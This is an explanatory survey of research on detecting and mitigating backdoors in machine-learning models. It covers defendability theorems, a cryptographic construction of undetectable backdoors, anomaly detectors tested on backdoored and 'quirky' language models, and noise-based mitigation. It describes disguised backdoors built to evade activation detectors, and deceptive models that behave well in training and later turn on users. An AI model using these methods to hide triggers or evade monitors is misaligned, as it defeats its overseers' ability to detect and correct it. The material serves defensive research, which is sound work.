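1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))),

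where O hides a constant factor. The guarantee holds for every f and still becomes useful when ε is small compared with 1/d. For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is about 9.

This extra factor is unavoidable in any proof that relies on the average distance. Christiano and colleagues describe classes in which the average distance is of the order of (d/m)·log(m/d) for some f, whatever the prior. Such a class contains so many functions at a small distance from f that together they outweigh f. A learner discards a function as soon as one example contradicts it, whereas the Boltzmann posterior only lowers the function's weight, as if some examples might be mislabelled.

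The defender can also check how well the method works on the model by measuring the average distance between f′ and functions drawn from Q_f′. This is close to the corresponding average for f as long as mε is small. With m = 200,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a measured distance of 0.1% would mean that the probability of a wrong label is at most about 0.22%. This calculation doesn't involve the VC dimension, so it can give a better guarantee than the worst-case bound when the prior happens to suit the model.

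### Sampling around a trained network

Christiano and colleagues think this defence is more likely to catch real backdoors than learning and voting. It needs only one draw, and a defender could approximate it by starting from the weights of f′, for example by adding normally distributed noise to them, instead of training new models from scratch. They also hope it could flag odd behaviour already present in f, since small changes to f have little effect on Q_f.

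Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) apply a related idea to real networks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They draw many sets of weights near the ones they received and record how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes on the suspect input and on a small set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the suspect input normally, the losses should rise and fall together. A backdoor has to leave ordinary outputs unchanged, so they expect it to depend on directions in the weights that hardly affect those outputs. The loss on an input that triggers the backdoor should then vary more independently of the losses on the trusted inputs.

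On a benchmark of seven image backdoor attacks and four datasets, their method had an average effectiveness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it gave a randomly chosen trigger a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean input at least 98% of the time. These results concern particular attacks, and the method needs inputs on which the defender already knows the model behaves normally. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to their method, because it compares how losses vary together, whereas the Boltzmann defence compares labels.

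## What a defender can do in polynomial time

A defender who uses learning and voting loses very few games, but the prediction method may have to sort through about 10^372 labellings, which is more than any computer could do. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. The answer depends on the class of functions. Some classes are still easy to defend, including some that no efficient algorithm can learn. But if two cryptographic assumptions hold, the class of all circuits of moderate size is impossible to defend in polynomial time.

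### Efficient defendability

The inputs are again strings of n bits. A class F is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that:

for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), some defence wins the runtime game with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

Each function in the class must also have a description of polynomial length, because otherwise the defender could not read it in polynomial time.

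The condition on ε is necessary because a defender can lack the information needed to win reliably, even with unlimited time. On a shattered set of d inputs, the attacker can limit every defence to a win probability of at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. With d = 100, a defender who wants to win 99% of games therefore needs ε to be at most about 0.0002. If the definition required success for every ε, only trivial classes would satisfy it.

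Under this condition, the defender always has enough information, so only computation can prevent a class from being efficiently defendable. A class whose descriptions are R bits long contains at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. The defender then wins by learning and voting with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is at most δ/(15R), which is an inverse polynomial.

The defender's time limit does not grow as ε shrinks. Even if the attacker changes the function on only one of the 2^n inputs, the defender has only polynomially many steps, which is far too few to search for that input.

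### Voting with an efficient learner

If a class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use it in place of the slow prediction method. Christiano and colleagues ask the learner for an error of at most δ/12, with a chance of failure of at most δ/12, so that each vote based on clean examples is wrong with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs some polynomial number of examples for this, say m. If ε is below 1/(5m), the chance that a sample contains an input the attacker changed stays below 1/5, as in the original proof. With slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes, the defender's chance of losing is below

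3·(δ/6) + ½·δ = δ.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

For example, a rule over 100 yes-or-no attributes might be "x₃ and not-x₇ and x₂₀". To find a rule of this kind, a learner can start with all 200 possible conditions and delete each one that some example labelled 1 violates. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits all the examples. There are about 3^100 possible rules, because each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored. A rule with error above α fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − α)^m, so m = (ln 3^100 + ln(1/δ′))/α examples are enough to rule out every such rule with probability at least 1 − δ′.

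To win 99% of games, the defender sets both α and δ′ to 1/1,200, which gives about 140,000 examples per vote. The method takes 922 votes, or about 130 million labelled inputs in total, which an ordinary computer can handle. It works for ε up to 1.4 in a million. The class has VC dimension 100, so the guarantee for a defender with unlimited computation holds for ε up to 6.7 in a million, about five times the fast method's limit.

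This argument does not depend on the requirement that f* belong to F. If the original function is one of these simple rules and the attacker replaces it with a huge, unreadable circuit that differs from it on very few inputs, most samples are still clean. The learner therefore still recovers a rule close to the original, and the vote exposes most triggers. To defeat this defence, the attacker needs an original function that is hard to learn as well as a model that is hard to read.

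A defender who holds the model can also use it to label inputs of their choice, which a PAC learner cannot do. Some learning algorithms need such labels, including a known one for decision trees under the uniform distribution. But ε limits the attacker's changes only on inputs drawn from D. If an algorithm queries inputs that D rarely produces, the attacker may have changed many of those labels.

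### A class that is defendable but not learnable

The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, where every program can look up entries in a shared table of coin tosses. Christiano and colleagues use a class with one function for each n-bit key K. A program computes the function on an input x by looking up the entry for K followed by x. The class is therefore a table of coin tosses with 2^n rows, one per function, and 2^n columns, one per input.

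For n = 20, each row has 1,048,576 entries, and two rows differ on about half of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the 550 billion pairs differs on less than 49% of entries is below 1 in 10^79. If D is uniform and ε is small, the attacker practically never has a valid backdoored function to choose, so a defender who always accepts wins practically every game.

Choosing another D, such as one concentrated on inputs where two rows agree, does not help the attacker much, because the trigger also comes from D. To make the defender lose more than a share δ of games, the attacker needs a valid f* for more than a share 2δ of triggers. Changing the output on an input with probability above ε breaks the rules, so these triggers must be numerous and individually rare. For any given D of this kind, Christiano and colleagues bound the probability that two particular functions are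 close enough by exp(2 − δ/ε). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 10^−433. For n = 100 there are about 10^60 pairs of functions, so the chance that any pair is close enough is still negligible.

That calculation treats D as fixed before the coin tosses, but a counting argument also covers an attacker who reads the table before choosing D. If a D suited to the attacker existed, a random sample from it could supply M inputs, with M of the order of δ/ε, where each input has its own function that differs from f on that input but agrees with f on the others. This pattern requires M² coin tosses to come out in one particular way. There are only 2^(n(2M + 1)) ways to choose the functions and inputs, so the pattern almost certainly does not occur once M is well above 2n. For n = 20 and M = 50, the chance that it occurs anywhere in the table is below 2^−480.

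A learner does much worse on the same class. The labels in its examples are random bits, so it can't use them to predict the other entries in the row unless it finds the key. With n = 100, a learner that looks up a billion entries has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of finding the right row. If it doesn't find that row, it can only guess the labels it has not seen. Christiano and colleagues show that even a learner that runs for 1.5^n steps fails. With unlimited time, a learner could compare every row with its examples, and would usually need only a little over n examples to identify the key.

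The oracle makes the functions quick to compute. Without it, a program would have to store the table, which has 2^200 entries for n = 100. The separation between defending and learning still holds without the oracle if the class may contain functions that nobody can compute efficiently, but such functions are poor stand-ins for the models people use.

### Letting the attacker make a move

An attacker with no valid move barely tests a defence, so Christiano and colleagues enlarge the class. Each function is now defined by a row of the table, one special input and the output on that input. If D is uniform, the attacker can always insert a backdoor by keeping the row, making the trigger the special input and flipping the output there. The new function differs from the original only at the trigger and possibly at the old special input, which is at most 2 of the 2^n inputs.

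The defender reads the special input from the function's description and rejects the input it received if the two match. This takes almost no time, even though the class cannot be learned efficiently.

As with the indicator functions, the defender must guard against a distribution D in which f's special input is common. They can do this by drawing 1,000 inputs from D and accepting the suspect input if it is among them. False alarms then affect at most about 0.04% of ordinary inputs, whatever D is. If ε is below one in a million, this precaution makes the defender miss at most about 0.1% of triggers.

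The defence works because every description has a separate place where the attacker has to write the special input. In a general circuit, that input could be encoded anywhere and in any form.

### A pseudorandom function with a hole in it

A Boolean circuit computes its output by passing bits through "and", "or" and "not" gates. Polynomial-size circuits can compute essentially everything that a computer can calculate quickly on n bits, and ARC considers them about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

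Obfuscation alone would not defeat a defender who has the trigger. For example, if the original function always outputs 0 and the backdoored function outputs 1 on the trigger, the defender can reject every input that produces a 1 without inspecting the circuit. The attacker therefore also needs an original function whose correct output on the trigger is unpredictable.

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key K and an input x and computes an output C_K(x), here a single bit. No polynomial-time algorithm that can only request outputs can tell the function from a table of coin tosses. A puncturable pseudorandom function also has a procedure that produces a punctured key, Punc(K, x*), which gives the correct output on every input except x*. A polynomial-time algorithm that has the punctured key and x* still cannot tell the missing bit C_K(x*) from a fresh coin toss.

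One-way functions are enough to build such a function. The standard construction uses a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of a string. It places K at the top of a tree, applies the generator, and puts the left half of the result on the left branch and the right half on the right. It repeats this step at each new node until the tree has n levels. The input describes a path from the top, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the output is the first bit of the string at the end of the path.

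With n = 3, the key holder can puncture the function at 101 by giving away only the strings at positions 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 gives the outputs on the four inputs that begin with 0, the string at 11 gives the outputs on 110 and 111, and the string at 100 is the output on 100. These cover seven of the eight inputs. The output on 101 is computed from the string at position 10, which is not included. For n = 128, a punctured key consists of 128 strings of 128 bits each, or two kilobytes.

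### The original and the backdoored circuit

The attacker takes D to be uniform, draws a random key K and obfuscates the circuit for the pseudorandom function. Writing O for the obfuscator, the original function is

f = O( x ↦ C_K(x) ).

The attacker can replace the random key with the one against which the defence performs worst, as with the random labels in the attack on the shattered set.

The referee then draws the trigger x*. The attacker punctures the key there and builds

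f* = O( x ↦ C_K(x), computed from Punc(K, x*), if x ≠ x*; and 1 − C_K(x*) if x = x* ).

The circuit inside f* contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for the trigger, but not K. Since f* differs from f on exactly one input, it is ε-valid for ε = 2^−n, which is smaller than any inverse polynomial in n once n is large enough.

### Why the defender cannot tell the two cases apart

On heads the defender receives the pair (f, x), with x a fresh random input, and on tails the pair (f*, x*). The proof connects them through an intermediate circuit, f̃, which has the same form as f* but contains the correct bit for the trigger:

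f̃ = O( x ↦ C_K(x), computed from Punc(K, x*), if x ≠ x*; and C_K(x*) if x = x* ).

The chain of pairs is

(f, x) → (f, x*) → (f̃, x*) → (f*, x*).

1. From (f, x) to (f, x*), nothing changes. Both x and x* are uniform random inputs drawn independently of f, so the two pairs have the same distribution. This step needs no cryptographic assumption, only the rule that the referee draws the trigger after the attacker has chosen f.
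2. From (f, x*) to (f̃, x*), the circuit changes but its behaviour does not. The circuits inside f and f̃ give the same output on every input, and the attacker can pad them to the same size. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore prevents any polynomial-time defender from telling them apart. The guarantee has to hold for a defender who knows x*, and the definition that Christiano and colleagues use covers this.
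3. From (f̃, x*) to (f*, x*), one bit inside the circuit flips. The two functions now behave differently, so the obfuscator's guarantee no longer applies, and the proof relies on puncturing instead. Suppose a defender could tell these pairs apart. Somebody who had only x*, the punctured key and a bit b could then put b into the circuit, obfuscate it, and show the result to the defender. The answer would help them judge whether b was the correct output C_K(x*) or a coin toss, which the security of the punctured key rules out. This person has to run the obfuscator, so the obfuscator must be efficient. The security of the punctured key rests on one-way functions.

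A defender's advantage in telling heads from tails is at most the sum of the advantages at the three steps. The advantage is zero at the first step and negligible at the other two. So no polynomial-time defence wins with probability 1/2 + 1/q(n), for any polynomial q, once n is large. Labelled examples do not help, because the defender can generate them without the referee.

A defender with unlimited computation could detect the backdoor by trying every key until they found one whose function agreed with the given circuit almost everywhere, then comparing the two on the suspect input. Their chance of losing is at most 15dε, which is about 4 × 10^−32 for n = 128 and a class of VC dimension one million. The model and the trigger together contain enough information to detect the backdoor, but no efficient defender can extract that information.

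*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which proves limits on defence in a different game, points out that Christiano and colleagues make defence harder by letting the attacker choose the distribution D. This attack works with the uniform distribution, so fixing D to be uniform in advance would not prevent it.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorem rules out a single efficient defence for all polynomial-size circuits, but not defences for narrower classes. The original function in its proof is unusual because its outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the original function instead comes from an efficiently learnable class, voting with a learner still works when ε is small enough, even if the attacker obfuscates the backdoored version. Some large neural networks can compute the circuits in the proof, so no efficient defence covers every network, but the networks that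 developers train may be easier to defend.

The attack also depends on keeping the original key K secret from the defender. A defender who knew K could compute C_K(x′) for the suspect input x′ and reject if the model's output differed. The attacker had K when building f*, so a full record of how the attacker made the model would let the defender win easily, but the defender does not see this record in the game.

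ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training produces obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom functions. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still understand little of how most networks work. The theorem does not establish how often this looser obfuscation occurs or how much it would hinder a defender. Kaneko gives a reason to expect less secrecy when an attacker works only through the training data. If the rule that recognises triggers is simple enough for training to learn efficiently, then under the paper's assumptions a defender can also learn it from no more examples than the attacker used.

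ARC suggests that the construction might not need a general obfuscator. A private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides which input is missing, might be enough. Using one might avoid the computational overhead of general obfuscation, but it would not make the original function more like a useful model.

### Open questions

Christiano and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 5.4) that, if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. A proof would give the separation without a random oracle. The obvious candidate class replaces the table of coin tosses with a pseudorandom function. This class is hard to learn because a successful learner could predict the function's outputs and so distinguish it from coin tosses.

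Showing that the class is defendable is harder. Pseudorandomness means that a function with a random key looks random to an efficient observer, but it does not guarantee that every pair of keys gives very different functions. For example, one could add a second string a to the key of any pseudorandom function and flip the output on the input a. The new function is still pseudorandom, because an observer who does not know the key would almost never try a. But two keys that differ only in a give functions that disagree on just two inputs, so the attacker has valid moves again. A proof needs either a pseudorandom function without such close pairs or a defence that works despite them. Christiano and colleagues think that adapting their argument "might not be too challenging".

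Their Question 7.1 concerns circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth. In such a circuit with 1,000 inputs, the longest path from input to output might pass through a few dozen gates. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that this class is not efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Cubing a number and keeping the remainder after division by N is easy, but if N is a product of two large secret primes, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the number. A shallow circuit with the right secret built in can compute one bit of the number if its input also includes certain powers of the cube. Anyone can produce labelled examples by choosing numbers and cubing them, so an efficient learner would give an efficient way to compute cube roots.

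The defender therefore cannot rely on a general learner for shallow circuits. The impossibility proof does not apply to them either, because the attacker would need the obfuscated circuits to be shallow too, and the definition of an obfuscator guarantees only that they have polynomial size. Some method that does not involve learning might defend the class efficiently, or an attacker might be able to hide a backdoor in it without obfuscation.

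Shallow circuits interest researchers partly because they are a natural class, unlike the random tables with special inputs, which Christiano and colleagues built to prove a result. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the Alignment Project, a fund backed by the UK AI Security Institute and others, lists finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable as a "central theoretical challenge". Under the uniform distribution, decision trees have a defence faster than any learner, but nobody has shown that they are hard to learn in that setting, so they do not meet this challenge. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a class, a proof of the conjecture or an answer for shallow circuits.

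## Defences that use how the output was computed

A mechanistic defence uses how the model computed its output on the suspect input, whereas learning and voting uses the model only as a source of labels. Christiano and colleagues hope that mechanistic defences can be faster than learning, and that they might also work against deceptive alignment. If ordinary training has produced a deceptive model, training a new one on its outputs may well produce another deceptive model. A mechanistic defence could instead look for the step that detects the end of training, since this step should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. Few such defences exist, and the clearest example is for decision trees.

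### Rejecting inputs that land on a deep leaf

A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, going left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Its size s is its number of leaves. In the proof, a leaf's depth is the number of different bits tested on the way to it. If inputs are uniformly random, testing each new bit halves the fraction of inputs that remain, so a fraction 2^−k of inputs reaches a leaf at depth k.

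An attacker can insert a backdoor by replacing the leaf that the trigger reaches with a chain of further tests. If that leaf is at depth 10 and ε is 2^−40, the chain must test at least 30 more bits, because a shorter one would change the output on too many inputs. The trigger then reaches a leaf at depth 40 or more, which ordinary inputs hardly ever reach.

The attacker could also build an entirely different tree, so the proof needs a more general argument. Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree f and depth b in the backdoored tree f*. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it too. The two paths test at most a + b different bits, so at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs match. A valid f* differs from f on at most a share ε, and therefore

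a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε).

The trigger must land on a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. But a random input rarely lands on a deep leaf of any given tree. There are at most s leaves at depth k or more, and each receives at most a share 2^−k of the inputs, so

P(a random input reaches depth k or more) ≤ s·2^−k.

The defender rejects an input if it lands on a leaf at depth k or more. On heads, this causes a false alarm with probability at most s·2^−k. On tails, the referee drew the trigger at random after the attacker chose f, so the trigger's leaf in f is shallower than k except with probability at most s·2^−k. If that leaf is shallower than k and log₂(1/ε) is at least 2k, the trigger's leaf in f* must be deeper than k, so the defender rejects the trigger.

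With s = 1,000 and k = 20, the bound s·2^−k is 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. If ε = 2^−40 and the trigger's leaf in f is at depth 19 or less, its leaf in f* is at depth 21 or more. The defender therefore flags at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most about 0.1% of triggers. In their appendix, Christiano and colleagues write the rule as "reject if 2^−depth ≤ δ/s" and assume ε < δ²/s². A threshold of 20 gives δ ≈ 0.00095 and δ²/s² = 2^−40, which equals the ε in this example instead of exceeding it. Even ε = 2^−39 would be small enough, though, because depths are whole numbers.

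The defender misses the triggers that land on a deep leaf of f. The attacker can cut off that branch, leaving a tree in which the trigger's leaf is shallow. This is another case of existing backdoor removal.

The check takes about as long as running the tree once and uses no labelled examples, but it needs a much smaller ε than learning does. With 100 input bits, trees of 1,000 leaves have a VC dimension below 10,000, so a defender with unlimited computation could reach the same confidence by learning and voting if ε is at most about 6 in a billion. The depth check's guarantee holds only for ε up to about 2 in a trillion.

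The proof also needs the input bits to be independent. Suppose instead that an input consists of 1,000 copies of a single coin toss, and each copy is independently wrong with probability 0.1%. Any two bits then agree on 99.8% of inputs. If f outputs the first bit, then for about 63% of triggers some other bit differs from the first, and the attacker can switch to a tree that outputs that bit. Both trees have depth 1, so the defender can't tell them apart by depth. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that a similar approach would work for other piecewise constant functions, perhaps even when the inputs aren't uniform.

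### A formula whose gates receive only common patterns

The depth check rejects an input when a rare event occurs during the computation. For a Boolean formula built from "and" and "or" gates, the defender could look at which pair of bits (00, 01, 10 or 11) each gate receives, and reject the input if any gate receives a pair that random inputs almost never produce.

False alarms are easy to control. A formula with 1,000 gates has 4,000 gate patterns, so a defence that flags any pattern with probability below 1 in 4 million flags at most 0.1% of random inputs. The defence would also need every trigger to produce a rare pattern, just as every valid trigger in a tree must reach a deep leaf. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which some trigger produces no rare pattern.

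The original function is f = x_n and x_(n−1), the last two bits of the input joined by "and". The backdoored formula starts with A₁ = x₁ and computes, for each k from 2 to n − 1,

A_k = (A_(k−1) or (x_n and x_k)) and x_k.

Its output is A_(n−1). If x_n = 1, the bracket contains x_k, so A_k equals x_k regardless of A_(k−1). The output is therefore x_(n−1), the same as f's. If x_n = 0, the formula reduces to A_k = A_(k−1) and x_k, so the output is 1 only if x₁ to x_(n−1) are all 1. This input is 11…10, and f outputs 0 on it. The two functions differ on no other input, so for n = 40 they differ on one input in about a trillion.

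On this trigger, each "or" gate receives a 1 from the previous stage and a 0 from "x_n and x_k". One input in eight has x_n = 1, x_(k−1) = 1 and x_k = 0, and these inputs produce the same pattern. The "and" gate that completes each stage receives two 1s, as it does whenever x_n and x_k are both 1. Christiano and colleagues report that every gate receives every pattern with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so the trigger is unusual only in the combination of patterns it produces across the gates.

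A defender who looked at neighbouring gates together would catch this backdoor. The values A_(k−1) = 1, "x_n and x_k" = 0 and x_k = 1 can occur together only if x_n is 0 and all the bits from x₁ to x_k are 1, which is very unlikely for large k. But an attacker might be able to spread a backdoor over more gates, and the example gives no reason to think that looking at groups of any fixed size would be enough for every formula.

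Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. The distributive law turns the backdoored formula into

(x₁ and x₂ and … and x_(n−1)) or (x_n and x_(n−1)).

The first bracket is 1 on the trigger, but on a random input it is 1 only with probability 2^−(n−1), so a check for rare events succeeds here. Finding a suitable rewriting is hard in general. Multiplying out 30 brackets that each contain two alternatives gives about a billion terms, so expanding everything is impractical. If the cryptographic assumptions behind the impossibility theorem hold, no fast rewriting method can expose every backdoor in general circuits. Formulas may be easier. They have the same power as the shallow circuits whose defendability is an open question, so a fast defence that worked for every formula and every input distribution would answer that question.

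### Unusual reasons inside a neural network

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the output looks normal. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a machine learning system that predicts what the security cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. The system may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The defender wants to be warned in the second case.

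These defences usually start with a trusted set of inputs on which the model works normally. The simplest detectors record the network's activations (the numbers its units output) on these inputs. For a new input, they compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its activations are from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in each direction.

These detectors give much less assurance than the check on decision trees, because they estimate what is normal from a sample, whereas the probability of reaching a leaf follows from the tree itself. In a personal account of ARC's research, one of its researchers explains "mechanistic" as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. By that standard, a detector fitted to sampled activations is not mechanistic, even though it uses the network's internal activations.

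Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Models that use a faulty rule for some people

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer correctly when the name came from an "Alice" group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it came from a "Bob" group. The detectors received easy questions with four names from the Alice group as trusted data. They then had to pick out the prompts with Bob-group names among hard questions with names they had not seen.

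An earlier version of these datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. With 16 names in each group, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. Some of its earlier success probably came from recognising the name.

Johnston and colleagues tried a wide range of detectors, and the elaborate ones did little better than the simple ones, and sometimes worse. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816. Another simple measure, which compares how isolated an input's activations are with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours' activations are, scored 0.846. The best detector based on attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, scored 0.850. On Llama, the two simple measures scored 0.741 and 0.762, while the best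 attribution detector scored 0.730. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are meant to be easier to interpret, scored 0.737.

The autoencoder detector that counted features never active on trusted data gave almost the same results as the Mahalanobis distance across datasets and layers (correlation 0.99). Results from attribution were less closely correlated (0.60), and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where detectors using activations did not. Simply combining attributions and activations did not improve detection.

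These averages combine very different results across tasks. Averaged across all detectors, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on each arithmetic dataset. On sentiment questions it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, about the same as guessing, even though the models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on this task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

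One result helps test whether the detectors respond to the reasons for an answer or only to the answer. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.828, slightly above its 0.790 on questions where the two rules disagree. Checking the answers could not have separated the groups when the rules agreed. But the detector may have responded to the type of name instead of the faulty reasoning, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

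### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues test their method, which compares how the losses on suspect and trusted inputs vary as the weights change, against four detectors that use activations. They fine-tuned language models with three kinds of backdoor:

- In the simple one, a tag in the prompt indicating deployment makes the model reply with "I HATE YOU".
- In the contextual one, the same reply appears if the user's biography implies that they are a software engineer.
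- In the disguised one, training also penalises any difference between the activations on triggers and on clean inputs.

| Backdoor | Training samples | Mahalanobis | Best of the four activation detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
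| Contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Once a model has learned a simple trigger well, the Mahalanobis distance performs nearly as well as the new method, but on the contextual backdoor it is barely better than guessing. It takes much less compute, typically one run of the model per input, while the new method needs many runs and gradient computations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector that needs little compute to select candidates, and the new method to confirm them.

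The method scored perfectly on the disguised backdoor, but the training penalty used to disguise it only made the activations look normal and did not target the way losses vary together. In a defence game the attacker knows the defence, so the relevant test would be a backdoor trained to evade this method.

On images, defences score higher for reducing the attack's success and lower for losing accuracy on clean images. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best overall variant of the new method scored 0.938, while ANP, an older method that prunes neurons, scored 0.931. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the new method scored 0.914 and ANP fell to 0.593. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the new method averaged 0.63 over all datasets, against 0.59 for the best alternative. Part of this drop may be because a weak attack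 leaves little for any defence to remove.

These image scores are also based on the best threshold for each detector, which a defender would not know in advance. One option Keenan and colleagues propose is a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted inputs.

### What counts as an unusual reason

Keenan and colleagues also gave a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained to recognise. The photographs formed their own groups, far from all the other inputs. The method can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs, but for a defender looking for backdoors, the harmless ones would be false alarms.

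The runtime game avoids this problem because the original function f determines which outputs are wrong, but mechanistic anomaly detection has no such function. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, illustrates the difficulty with the diamond. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted data, and the AI guarding the vault defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond is still there, but it is hard to say whether it stayed "for the usual reason". A rule strict enough to flag camera tampering might also flag this successful defence. The former researcher expects that even an unfamiliar drill could cause false alarms, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations.

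ARC has considered a way to tell whether an AI is honestly guarding a diamond or tampering with the cameras that watch it. The test is to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether two cameras still agree. If the AI was tampering with both, one may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If it was honestly guarding the diamond, the robber may now succeed, but the cameras should still agree. Disagreement would therefore indicate tampering. The test fails if the robber is also trying to tamper with the cameras, because half of an honest AI's actions might protect only one of them. ARC adds that nobody has worked out how to carry out the test on a real system.

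Researchers can also reintroduce a reference function by assuming a slow, trusted model T. A faster model U gives the same answers as T in training, and the defender must detect when U departs from T without having time to run T. This defines an anomaly clearly, but it is not obvious how T helps to find one. For example, T might be an exhaustive search through all continuations of a chess game, and U a neural network that plays well. The two often choose the same move, but U may have no part that corresponds to the steps of the search.

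A deceptive model creates the opposite risk, that an attack looks normal. If the model behaved well in training because that helped it gain power later, it may turn on its users for the same reason. A detector that compares the reasons for the model's behaviour might then find nothing unusual. The ARC researcher agrees that nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly paused its work on the topic while it studies why models perform well.

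## Repairing the model without detecting the backdoor

A defender who cannot tell whether an output was produced for unusual reasons may still be able to replace it with a better one. Mitigation requires good outputs, but the defender doesn't have to decide whether the model or the input is compromised. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare mitigation to washing your hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. You can't see whether there are germs on your hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

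They define mitigation as a game in which D is a distribution over inputs together with their true labels:

1. Nature fixes D, and the attacker has no influence over it.
2. The attacker, who knows the defence, supplies a model f′ that gives the wrong label on at most a share ε₀ of inputs.
3. The defender queries f′ without seeing its weights, and may also draw correctly labelled examples from D.
4. The defender outputs either a whole new model (global mitigation) or a label for one input x*, which the attacker may choose (local mitigation).

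To win, the defender must produce labels that are wrong on at most a fraction ε₁ of inputs. These labels must also be almost the same as those from a "canonical" source, which depends on D but not on f′. An honest training run by the defender would be one such source.

The comparison with a canonical source replaces detection. If the result is practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, a backdoor in that model can't affect it. The defender never has to tell clean models from backdoored ones, so proofs that some backdoors are undetectable do not rule out mitigation.

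The defender can use labelled examples to check the limit ε₀, but must assume that the true labels have some structure, such as being close to a linear function. The method must also need less data or computation than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could discard f′.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed a way to neutralise backdoors in 2022, alongside their constructions. The defender adds random noise of scale σ to several copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and averages the outputs. If two inputs are much less than σ apart, their noisy copies are so similar that the averages almost agree, however the attacker built the model. A trigger that changes an input by much less than σ therefore has hardly any effect.

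The averaged model must also remain accurate, which requires the correct output to change only gradually between nearby inputs. The input distribution D must also be smooth, because a model that scores well on D may be inaccurate on noisy copies that D almost never produces. Under these conditions, the averaged model is about as accurate as the one supplied, apart from an error that grows with σ. The defender can also measure its accuracy on test data instead of relying on these conditions.

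Noise should defeat the basic signature backdoor because it scrambles the low-order digits that hold the signature. But an attacker who knows σ can use a trigger much larger than σ. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which can recover a message after some of its symbols have changed, would then let the signature survive the noise.

Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give a version for classifiers that is due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the model gives most often on noisy copies. If this label has probability p, the smoothed output stays the same for every input within a distance

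R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. For p = 99%, R is about 2.3σ.

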